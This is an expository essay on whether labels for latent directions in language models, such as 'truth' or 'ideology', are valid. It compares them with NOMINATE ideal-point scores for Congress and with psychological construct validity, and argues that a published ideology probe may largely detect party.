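# Does a latent direction mean what its label says? Lessons from ideal-point models of voting

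## What does a label on a latent direction claim?

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks, and they often report that a direction in a network's internal numbers stands for truth, deception, or refusal. Political scientists have made claims of the same form since the 1950s. They compute a position on a line for every member of the US Congress, using only the record of yea and nay votes, and call one end of the line liberal and the other conservative. In both fields, researchers calculate the positions but choose the name themselves, so the name can be wrong even when the calculation fits the data very well. Psychologists ran into this problem first, with tests of personality and intelligence.

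### Four ways to find a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for each word or fragment of a word. These numbers, called activations, can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number. A latent direction is a line through this space, specified by a second vector, v, with the same number of entries. An input's score along the line is the dot product of its activations and v, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of v. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines measuring a feature as taking this dot product.

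Researchers usually obtain v in one of four ways.

The most familiar way to find a labeled direction is with a linear probe. A researcher collects inputs and marks each one 1 or 0 for the concept, for example 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The researcher then fits weights w and a threshold b so that σ(w·a + b) is close to the marks, where a is the activation vector and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w are the direction. The label comes before the direction here, because the probe is fitted to the marks.

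Another method takes less computation because it skips the fitting. It averages the activations over inputs that show the concept, averages them over inputs that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), work on refusal and on truthfulness uses this method, with a set of contrasting prompts for each concept. The label again comes first, because the researcher has to sort the inputs into two groups before averaging.

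Principal components analysis needs no marks. It finds the direction along which the activations spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to that one, and so on. The researcher looks at which inputs land at either end and picks a word, so the label comes after. (A researcher who runs the analysis on nothing but true and false statements has half chosen the word already.)

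With a sparse autoencoder, the label also comes after the direction is found. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large set of directions called features. A person or, quite often, another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Researchers usually test the description by using it to predict when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that passing this test separates the contexts where the feature is active from those where it is not, but does not confirm the feature's causal role.

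### The ideal-point model

Carroll (2023), in *Ideal Point Estimation*, describes the core idea of political scientists' ideal-point models as a low-dimensional structure of preferences that explains what people choose. In these models, each legislator has a favourite policy, called the ideal point, on a line or in a plane, and tends to vote for whichever outcome is nearer to it.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive an equation from this picture in a few steps. Roll call j offers a yea outcome at position ζ_j and a nay outcome at position ψ_j. Legislator i, with ideal point x_i, gets from each outcome a utility equal to minus the squared distance to it, plus a random disturbance for everything the model leaves out. The legislator votes for the outcome with the higher utility. Subtract one utility from the other and the squared term in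 x_i cancels, which leaves a straight-line function of x_i. With normally distributed disturbances the result is:

P(legislator i votes yea on roll call j) = Φ(β_j·x_i − α_j)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The discrimination parameter β_j equals 2(ζ_j − ψ_j)/σ_j, the gap between the two outcomes relative to the size of the noise, σ_j. In one dimension, α_j equals (ζ_j² − ψ_j²)/σ_j and sets how hard it is to get a yea.

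If a bill would move policy from 0 to 1 and σ = 1, then β = 2 and α = 1. A legislator at −1 votes yea with probability Φ(2·(−1) − 1) = Φ(−3), or about 0.001. The probability is Φ(−1), about 0.16, for a legislator at 0, the nay outcome, and Φ(1), about 0.84, for one at 1. The even-odds point is α/β = 0.5, halfway between the two outcomes. If β were 0 and α still 1, every legislator would vote yea with probability 0.16, and the roll call would carry no information about position. If β were −2, legislators further toward the negative end of the line would be more likely to vote yea.

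We can't observe x, β or α, so we have to estimate them from the votes. Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 individual votes on 1,073 roll calls in the US House that sat from 1999. The model classified 89.9% of those votes correctly, and 1,007 of the roll calls discriminated between members along the dimension.

The equation is not specific to politics. Educational testers use it with exam questions in place of roll calls, and they call x "ability". Bonica (2016), in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, thinks political scientists rely too heavily on this parallel. Examiners design their questions to measure an ability, whereas legislatures vote on whatever comes up. An issue that comes to a vote a hundred times therefore affects the recovered line far more than one that comes up once.

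NOMINATE is the family of methods that includes DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used scores for Congress. It replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped utility, which Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, write as b·exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance to the outcome and b (their β, which is not the discrimination parameter) sets how strongly distance counts relative to noise. Under squared distance, the difference between two outcomes matters more the further away both of them are, whereas under the bell-shaped utility it fades when both are far away. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, illustrate this with a legislator who wants no new fighter jets and must choose between 1,000 and 998. The bell-shaped utility makes this legislator almost indifferent, while squared distance implies a bigger difference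 than between 60 jets and 58. They used the data to decide between the two shapes and got something very close to the bell for nearly the whole history of Congress, but found that the choice has relatively little effect on the ideal points. According to Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, DW-NOMINATE also replaces the logit errors of earlier versions with normal ones and gives each dimension its own weight, but none of these modelling choices has much bearing on what to call the line.

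### Where the name comes in

Both problems begin with a table of data, and the parts of the two tables correspond closely.

| | Voting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Row | a legislator | an input |
| Column | a roll call | one coordinate of the activations |
| Cell | yea or nay | a number |
| Score for a row | ideal point | position along the direction |
| Weight on a column | discrimination parameter | entry of the direction vector |
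| Name | "liberal–conservative" | "truth", "refusal" |

Methods from either column can be used in the other. Clinton and colleagues ran principal components analysis on the same House votes to compare it with their own estimator. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, treats discrimination parameters as the equivalent of factor loadings, the weights that tie each observed variable to a hidden one. He interprets a dimension by looking at the votes with the largest discrimination parameters. Bonica did something similar to probing when he trained a supervised model to predict DW-NOMINATE scores from campaign contributions.

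Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row, the name, appears nowhere in the fit. The likelihood of a roll-call record contains votes, positions and roll-call parameters. Replacing "liberal" with "northern" or "pro-business" at the end of the line would change none of the numbers. The fit also leaves open which way the axes point. Bonica writes of DW-NOMINATE that ideology is "an interpretation given by the researcher". Voteview's *About the project* describes the main dimension through most of American history as liberal against conservative. Poole and Rosenthal's algorithm used no information about party, and they read its two dimensions either as economic and regional or, after rotating the axes, as ideology and party loyalty. They wrote that having more than one summary was "not troubling".

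In *NOMINATE*, a short history of the method, Poole says that he started with a theory of ideology and built the scaling procedure to test it. The researchers therefore had the label in mind from the start, although it was not part of the equation.

This also applies to a probe, even though a person supplies the labels, because the fitting routine receives only a column of ones and zeros. Suppose every true statement in the training set is one that people commonly repeat, and no false statement is. Then labeling the statements as "true" or as "commonly repeated" produces the same column, and the routine fits the same w.

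The comparison with voting models is limited because interpretability researchers can run experiments that political scientists cannot. They can alter a network's activations partway through a computation and watch what changes in the output, which is the basis of steering. They can also make new inputs at will. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model add or remove the first person in product reviews, turning "Would recommend" into "I would recommend", to see whether a sentiment score moved. Since political scientists can't change a senator's ideal point and hold the vote again, and have to wait for Congress to set its agenda, interpretability researchers have less excuse for leaving a label unchecked.

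The size of activation space makes a label on a direction harder to support. A House term also produces about a thousand columns, but Poole and Rosenthal found that one dimension accounted for about 80% of individual decisions and a second added only about 3 points. The dimension they named therefore dominates the data, which a direction in activation space need not do. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) observes that with enough nonlinear features, even random ones, a linear readout can recover almost any reasonably smooth target, so a high probe score is compatible with a variable that carries only a small share of the variance. Also, once the coordinates outnumber the training examples, some direction will separate those examples under practically any labels, even random ones. Scoring on held-out inputs guards against this, as does a control that Hewitt and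 Liang introduced in 2019. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* describes the control, which involves randomising the labels, retraining the probe, and reporting how much better it does on the real labels.

### What psychologists ask of a test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) provides the standard vocabulary for judging such labels. It defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is supposed to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. The question arises whenever no single outside standard can define the construct.

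Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number and a description of the study are enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, which could also make students sweat over exams. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further imagined results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others because they make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

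Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divide this evidence into two kinds. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same concept. Discriminant validity is separation between a measure and measures of other concepts it might be confused with. Even a test with convergent validity can fail if it correlates too highly with a test it was meant to differ from.

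Their classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of ordinary mental alertness. Because the social intelligence subtests had more in common with a different test than with each other, there was little reason to give whatever they measured its own name.

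Both checks have since been used in AI evaluation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses them through a latent factor model, which is closely related to the ideal-point model, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 benchmarks. The second paper reports that the concepts are often defined so loosely that a weak correlation could mean bad measurement or just disagreement about what the word means. The same difficulty applies to labels on latent directions.

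Agreement with human labels is not a final test either. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot, and that it later replaced touch as the standard. When a probe for truth disagrees with its annotators, the annotators may be wrong. But the thermometer became the standard because of its regular results and, eventually, a theory of heat.

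Philosophers of measurement still disagree about what validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach, on which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other things. Borsboom's account, the main realist alternative, requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for a benchmark of "reasoning", because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. The requirement is harder to dismiss for a labelled direction, because the direction is inside the model and the label is usually meant to describe what is inside.

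### Predicting, representing, using

When researchers call a direction "truth", they may be claiming that it predicts the concept, that it represents only that concept, or that the model uses the direction. Each claim needs its own evidence. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often use causal language to report correlational evidence.

Prediction is the easiest claim to establish. For a truth direction, it means that true statements score higher than false ones on inputs not used to find the direction. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

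Even a perfect AUROC does not show that the direction represents the concept alone, as Klein proves. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and define N the same way for some other attribute. One score equals T, and a second equals T + 0.5N. The second score is 0 or 0.5 when the concept is absent and 1 or 1.5 when it is present, so it also ranks every positive above every negative. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, although the second also changes with N when T is fixed.

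This happens in practice. Klein built scores for whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using training reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, nine of the scores were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food shifted these "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Training on reviews where opinions of food and service were unrelated removed much of the effect, so it came largely from the training examples. Mixing is not inevitable, however. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes trained on two small models performed at chance on concepts other than their own, as they should if the concepts are cleanly separated. No one can test that a score measures "nothing else", but a researcher can check the most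 likely alternatives, and Klein claims no more than that.

The claim that the model uses the direction is a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case the direction would predict the refusal without causing it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found what may be such a direction in a small Qwen model. The direction carried statistically significant information about whether the model would give in and change its answer, but removing it had no effect on this behaviour.

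A network may well compute with a mixture such as T + 0.5N, so evidence that it uses a direction also doesn't show that the direction represents T alone. Altering the mixed direction will change the output, but the label "T" will still be wrong.

For roll calls, the matching claim would be that legislators actually decide by comparing distances along a liberal–conservative line. Carroll and colleagues decline to make that claim. They describe legislators as acting "as if" they had the model's utility functions, and acknowledge that different assumptions about the noise could change the shape of those functions with little effect on the predicted votes.

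## What does agreement with other measures show?

The best-known evidence for calling the main line in congressional voting "liberal–conservative" comes from interest-group ratings. Each year Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group, picks a set of votes and uses them to rate every member of Congress from 0 to 100. The American Conservative Union (ACU), a conservative group, does the same. Both groups are open about their politics. If their ratings put members in the same order as NOMINATE does, the name has some support from outside the model's fit.

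### Ratings, hit rates and rival estimators

In *Dimensions of Interest Group Evaluation of the U.S. Senate, 1969-1978*, Poole (1981) used only interest groups' ratings of senators. He treated a high rating as a sign that the senator was close to the group, looked for positions that would reproduce the ratings, and found one dimension common to the groups. In *The Dynamics of Interest Group Evaluations of Congress*, Poole and Rosenthal (1998) applied a similar model to 203,387 ratings by 59 groups between 1959 and 1981. They found two dimensions, and the first accounted for about 75% of the variance.

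The ADA's and ACU's ratings agree closely even though they use different votes. In 1995, only one of the 20 Senate votes the ADA chose was also on the ACU's list. Yet Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999), in *The R² = .93*, found that in 1996 one group's ratings explained 96% of the variance in the other's for the Senate and 95% for the House.

They then found a pattern in the remaining few percent. Between 1971 and 1996 the ACU gave House members 1,031 scores of 0, its most liberal rating. Only 18.5% of those scores were matched by a perfect 100 from the ADA, and only 44% by a 90 or more. Each group gives its allies a wide range of scores and its opponents scores near zero. So two measures can share 95% of their variance and still disagree systematically about which members are the most extreme.

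These ratings are also not fully independent of NOMINATE, because the groups build them from roll calls. Campbell and Fiske wanted agreement between different measures, but a hand-picked sample of votes is not very different from the full record, and the groups mainly add the label. Brunell and colleagues found that House Democrats' ADA scores from 1971 to 1996 covered nearly the whole range. A high correlation from those years therefore required the ratings to distinguish members of the same party, which makes it better evidence for "ideology" than the same correlation would be today, when the parties are further apart.

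Poole and Rosenthal's second piece of evidence was the share of votes that the line classifies correctly. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, in *X-Politics*, put it at about 93% for the Congress that sat in 2007 and 2008. They warn that this percentage can overstate the model's success, because predicting that everyone votes with the winning side also works well on a lopsided vote. The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 to 20, so that prediction is right for 78% of senators and wrong for 20 of them. Their model misclassified three senators and got 97% right. They prefer to measure the share of those 20 errors that the model eliminates, which is (20 − 3)/20 = 0.85.

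This correction accounts for lopsided votes but not for party. Two other political scientists, Tausanovitch and Warshaw, report that a member's party alone predicts over 90% of roll-call behaviour in recent Congresses, so 93% is weak evidence that the line measures anything more than party.

Agreement between estimation methods doesn't show that a dimension's label is correct either. McCarty and colleagues mapped the Senate of 1967–68 in two very different ways. For the first map, they calculated how often each pair of senators disagreed and treated those rates as distances, much as one could map the United States from a table of driving distances. For the second, they ran NOMINATE on the votes themselves. The two maps were essentially the same, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the votes rather than from NOMINATE's equations. But both methods used the same votes, so anything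 that shapes those votes, such as party pressure, will show up in both maps.

### Six measures that agree about party

Tausanovitch and Warshaw published a harder test in 2017. They collected six measures of where candidates for Congress stand, none of them taken from votes in Congress:

- answers to a policy questionnaire
- voting records in state legislatures
- who follows the candidate on Twitter
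- who donates to the candidate
- where survey respondents place the candidate
- where political experts place the candidate

The people who built these measures all described them as measures of ideology, and other researchers had been using them more or less interchangeably.

All six measures identify a candidate's party, typically with more than 95% accuracy. Within a party they agree much less. The average correlation between two of the measures was 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans, so one measure accounts for about 33% of the variance in another among Democrats and 18% among Republicans. Pooling the parties hides this disagreement. Most of the spread in the pooled data is between Democrats and Republicans, so any two measures that identify party correctly will correlate strongly.

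The comparison with roll calls gave similar results. No measure explained more than 60% of the variation in DW-NOMINATE among Democrats, or more than about a third among Republicans. For House candidates measured before they first took office, no measure explained more than about a third in either party. Peter King, a Republican congressman, voted like one of the most liberal members of his party, but survey respondents placed him in its conservative half, as did the estimate based on his Twitter followers.

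Tausanovitch and Warshaw offer two explanations. Donors, Twitter users and legislators may be responding to different things, in which case no common ideology mainly drives all six measures. Or each measure may capture the same ideology with a lot of noise. Random noise can't be the full explanation, though, because the measures also show different histories of polarization. In roll calls, nearly all the polarization between 1980 and 2012 came from Republicans moving right. In donations, most of it came from Democrats, and it began only in the mid-1990s.

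DW-NOMINATE still captures more than party membership. McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, points out that the scores explain a good deal of the disagreement among Republicans over measures that a Republican administration had proposed. Tausanovitch and Warshaw likewise found that DW-NOMINATE predicts votes clearly better than party does. So the scores do order members within a party, but it is unclear whether that order matches what people mean by "more liberal".

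Newer data strengthen this doubt. In *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026) compared scores based on roll-call votes, donations and the text of campaign websites for House candidates from 2016 to 2024. Among Democrats, the correlation between donation scores and NOMINATE was 0.017. Whether more conservative Democrats appeared to vote against their party more often also depended on the measure. For the same 493 observations, the estimated slope was 0.729 with NOMINATE, 0.211 with campaign websites, and 0.036 with donations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Meisels and colleagues think the NOMINATE estimate is partly inflated because the same votes are used to calculate both variables in the regression.

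Their remedy is a consensus score, which positions candidates to best preserve the distances between them across all the measures. They decline to say what the shared component is. It could be sincere belief, strategic positioning, "or even partisan strength".

### A probe for ideology

This history matters for interpretability because researchers have used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels for a probe. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three chat models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. They used first-dimension scores for the president and everyone who served in the House or Senate during the 2019–21 Congress, 552 politicians in all.

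For each politician, the researchers asked each model to generate a statement by that person and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Before the model wrote anything of its own, they recorded the activations of its attention heads, which are components inside each layer that gather information from earlier words. Each model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They fitted a separate linear probe for every head by ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights.

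They fitted each probe on half the politicians and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the predictions and the true scores separately and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Result from Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
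|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Best head, sin(10 × score) | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| News outlets, 32 best heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength against rated slant | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

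The nonlinear probes did no better overall, which supports the claim that the information is available along a straight line. The shuffled scores and the sine were checks on whether a linear probe could fit arbitrary labels, and it could not. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have a linear representation of American political ideology.

### What a party detector would score

Suppose a probe knew only which party each politician belonged to. How high would its rank correlation with DW-NOMINATE be?

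If we rank the members from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, the ranks are spread evenly, so their variance is 1/12. If the parties are equal in size and no Democrat scores to the right of any Republican, Democrats fill the ranks from 0 to ½, averaging ¼, and Republicans fill those from ½ to 1, averaging ¾.

Take first a detector that outputs 0 for every Democrat and 1 for every Republican. Its variance is ½·½ = ¼, and its covariance with the ranks is ½·¾ − ½·½ = 1/8. The correlation is therefore

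(1/8) / √(1/12 · 1/4) = √(3·½·½) ≈ 0.866.

This detector knows nothing about ideology within either party, and it scores higher than the best single head in any of the three models.

Ties raise its correlation somewhat, because it leaves members tied when it has no information about their order. A linear probe gives nearly everyone a different number, so it has to put them in some order. Suppose a detector puts all Democrats below all Republicans but orders the members of each party at random. If the parties are equal in size and ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, the two sets of ranks share only the party averages, which lie ¼ on either side of the middle. The covariance is (¼)² = 1/16, both variances are 1/12, and the correlation is 12/16 = 0.75. With a 53% to 47% party split, it would be 0.747.

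For a linear probe, 0.75 is the fairer comparison, and the best heads exceed it. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and has an average rank correlation of r within them, its overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r. On these assumptions, a correlation of 0.854 implies an r of about 0.42, and the other two models' correlations imply 0.38 and 0.44. This within-party agreement is about as strong as the agreement among Tausanovitch and Warshaw's measures for Republicans, which they thought too weak to treat the measures as interchangeable.

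So the probes probably pick up something besides party, but a reader can't tell from 0.854 how much of it is ideology. Party alone accounts for three quarters of the possible correlation. The within-party correlation of 0.42 is inferred from idealised assumptions and averaged over the two parties, so an r of 0.83 among Democrats and zero among Republicans would give the same total. It also may not reflect ideology, since a probe that had picked up which Democrats represent big cities would also order Democrats better than chance. The direct check is to compute the correlation separately for each party, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports either figure.

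The controls don't distinguish a party detector from an ideology detector. Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores across all 552 people, which removes the scores' link to party as well as to ideology, so both detectors would do equally badly on the shuffled scores. Shuffling scores only within each party would have been more informative, because a party detector would do as well on those scores as on the real ones.

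The sine keeps some information about party, even though it looks as if it should scramble the scores. Every Democrat between −0.63 and −0.31 gets a positive value, and every Republican between 0.31 and 0.63 gets a negative one. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets sin(−4) ≈ 0.76, and a Republican at 0.5 gets sin(5) ≈ −0.96. If much of each party sits in those ranges, a party detector will predict the sine moderately well, which may be why the probes reached 0.55 on it and only 0.15 on shuffled scores.

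A made-up chamber shows how much party alone can explain. Its two parties are equal in size, and their scores are normally distributed around −0.45 and 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. In this chamber, a probe that outputs one number per party explains the following shares of variance (R²). The last column shows results for the best heads from the real experiment, which also included the cube of the score.

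| Target | Party only, made-up chamber | Kim and colleagues, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Score cubed | 0.55 | 0.60–0.63 |
| sin(10 × score) | 0.20 | 0.26–0.30 |

The real probes' scores fall in the same pattern as the party-only probe's. They are a little higher on the cube and the sine, which may be another sign of order within parties, or may only mean that the real Congress is shaped differently from the made-up one. Either way, a party detector would produce roughly the same drop from 0.82 to 0.61 to 0.30, so the drop can't count as evidence against the probes being party detectors.

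### News outlets, foreign parties and steering

Kim and colleagues also worried that the models had simply memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are widely available online. To test this, they applied the probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. They prompted the models for a statement from each outlet by name and compared the probes' predictions with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least three analysts rate each article, including one each from the left, centre and right.

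The correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 are the best evidence in the paper that the direction is about more than politicians. News outlets have no voting record and don't belong to a party, so the probes can't be recovering stored NOMINATE scores or party membership. But people associate Fox News with Republicans, so a direction for "goes with Republicans" would carry over to news outlets just as a direction for "conservative" would.

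The earlier calculation also applies here, because it uses only ranks and doesn't need a gap between two camps. A detector that sorted outlets into a left half and a right half, and ordered each half at random, would score 0.75. The three results fall on either side of 0.75. A noisy detector of slant along the whole scale could produce the same figures, so the result is compatible with a fine-grained ideology direction but doesn't require one. It broadens what the probe applies to but gives little evidence of how finely the probe can tell positions apart.

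In an appendix, Kim and colleagues used Llama-2 to apply the same probes to 411 political parties outside the United States, and compared the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research dataset on parties' positions. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. A probe that detected only American party membership should fail completely on the New Zealand parties, so this result counts against the narrowest party reading. However, the 411 parties are spread across many countries, so each country's correlation is probably based on only a few parties.

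In the steering experiment, Kim and colleagues added a multiple of each probe's weights to the activations of its head while the model wrote an essay. They steered between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads, at seven strengths. This produced 1,134 essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each essay from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings closely matched the average of ten human raters. Stronger steering to the right produced more conservative essays in all three models, most reliably in Llama-2.

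Pushing Llama-2 along these directions shows that they can affect what a model writes, which no correlation could show. It doesn't show whether the directions represent party or ideology, because the essays take the parties' positions, and a model imitating a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would write much the same. When pushed right, Llama-2 wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. It supported a 2024 law on nuclear energy in both directions, with arguments about climate and disadvantaged communities when pushed left and about dependence on Russia and China when pushed right.

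Llama-2's later heads carry information about DW-NOMINATE, but steering them has no visible effect on the slant of the model's essays. A head in layer 26 predicted DW-NOMINATE with a correlation of 0.840, the seventh best of the 1,024 heads. But when Kim and colleagues steered only the heads from layer 22 upward, the correlation between steering strength and slant was −0.022, compared with 0.540 when they steered the earlier layers.

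### Newer models and the European Parliament

Kim and colleagues repeated the probing on Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, and again found predictive heads in the middle layers. The fullest repetition so far is a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), which reproduced the 0.854 for Llama-2 and got 0.881 for Llama-3.1 and 0.833 for Qwen-2.5. The result also held for three Congresses that sat between 1999 and 2005, with best heads from 0.798 to 0.874. It therefore extends beyond one Congress and beyond models from 2023. But the newer models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so how the largest current models would do is an open question.

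Nourji also ran a control in which the prompt told the model to spell the politician's name backwards instead of asking for a political statement. Probes trained on these activations still reached 0.771 for Llama-2, 0.682 for Llama-3.1 and 0.692 for Qwen-2.5. So even when the task has no political content, the activations contain enough information about the person for a probe to come close to a party detector's 0.75, and in one model to exceed it. Probes score between 0.08 and 0.20 higher with the political prompt. Nourji concludes that part of the signal comes from what the model associates with a name, including party and reputation, and that this limits any claim to have isolated ideology itself.

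The European Parliament is in principle a better test, because its members sit in several groups and a detector can't succeed just by telling two parties apart. Nourji trained new probes on NOMINATE-style scores for 695 members from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen-2.5.

A detector that knew only the groups and their left-to-right order should score higher with more groups, so the drop doesn't prove that the American result was only party. With k equal groups that don't overlap, such a detector scores 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two groups and 0.96 for five. Real groups overlap, so the true ceiling is lower. Still, a correlation of 0.415 suggests that Llama-2 often couldn't place a member even by group. The models may know little about these people. Nourji thinks so too, noting that European members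 probably appear less often in English text, and adds that the European left–right line may not match the American one. Age doesn't explain the drop, since American politicians from the same years gave high scores.

Nourji found that the heads that predict best for Americans also tend to predict best for Europeans. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.85 to 0.92, while the correlation of either ranking with the one for the name-spelling task was 0.48 to 0.62. This suggests that political prompts rely on some shared components, but it doesn't show what those components compute. The two political prompts also have nearly the same wording.

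In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single axis makes it easy to confuse political concepts. They built directions for four political dimensions in eight open models and report that these can separate confounded concepts. However, adding dimensions doesn't remove the confound with party if Democrats and Republicans differ on all four.

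Nourji lists party-controlled analyses among the work still to do. The simplest needs no new experiment, because Kim and colleagues have released their data and code. Anyone could split the probe's predictions for the 552 politicians by party and compute the rank correlation within each party.

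## Can a division between parties pass for ideology?

Much of what the US Senate votes on has little to do with how much government should do. In *Beyond Ideology*, Frances Lee (2009) separated these disputes from ideological ones and found that Democrats and Republicans tend to fight over both. Lee attributes this to the parties' competition for power, which gives senators a reason to oppose the other side even where liberals and conservatives broadly agree.

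An ideal-point model can't distinguish a party division from an ideological one, because it doesn't use the text of bills. A Senate of 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans might vote on cutting welfare and on which states get new post offices. If every Republican votes yea on both and every Democrat votes nay, the two columns of data are identical, so the model has to give both votes the same discrimination parameter. Lee wrote that any issue on which the parties take opposing stands will appear on the first dimension, "whether or not it has any ideological content".

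The history of particular issues fits this account. Civil rights and abortion once lay off the main dimension of congressional voting, and now they line up with it. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, suggest that the parties simply moved to opposite sides of these issues. That alone could have produced the change, even if no member came to see a new connection between abortion and, say, taxes. They also cite Jeffery Jenkins's research on the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and where the stable, low-dimensional pattern disappears. (A wartime legislature differs from a peacetime one in plenty of other ways, so this is only suggestive.)

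### Simulated legislatures

Nobody knows how many separate issues lie behind real votes, so Aldrich and colleagues simulated legislatures in which they set the number themselves. Each legislature had 101 members, 51 in one party and 50 in the other. Every member had a position on each of p issues, where p was 1 through 10, 15, or 20. Within each party, members' positions on each issue were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to their positions on the other issues.

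They then set the party averages a distance D apart on one to four of the issues, varying D from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.5. On the remaining issues, the two parties had the same average.

To create each roll call, the researchers drew a proposal and a status quo at random from a sphere in the p-dimensional space. Members then voted much as they do in Clinton and colleagues' squared-distance model. For each legislature, the researchers generated 5,000 roll calls, discarded the nearly unanimous ones and kept a random 525 of the rest, matching the Senate's average for a two-year Congress between 1945 and 2010. They ran 3,600 of these simulations and analysed each with W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE.

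Each simulated party was only a cluster of members with similar positions, without leaders, discipline or control over what came to a vote. Aldrich and colleagues wanted to know whether party divisions could mislead the method even when every member votes sincerely, whereas Lee's argument concerns senators who vote as a team for reasons other than policy.

To judge how many dimensions a voting record needs, researchers usually look at a fit statistic called the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE. It extends the calculation for the Open Housing Act to a whole set of roll calls:

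APRE = Σ(minority votes − classification errors) / Σ(minority votes)

Both sums run over all the roll calls. Guessing that everyone votes with the winning side gives an APRE of 0, and classifying every vote correctly gives 1. If one roll call has 20 minority votes and 3 errors, and another has 45 minority votes and 9 errors, the APRE is (17 + 36)/65, or about 0.82. Researchers add dimensions one at a time and stop when they judge that another hardly raises the APRE. In recent Senates, adding a second dimension doesn't raise it.

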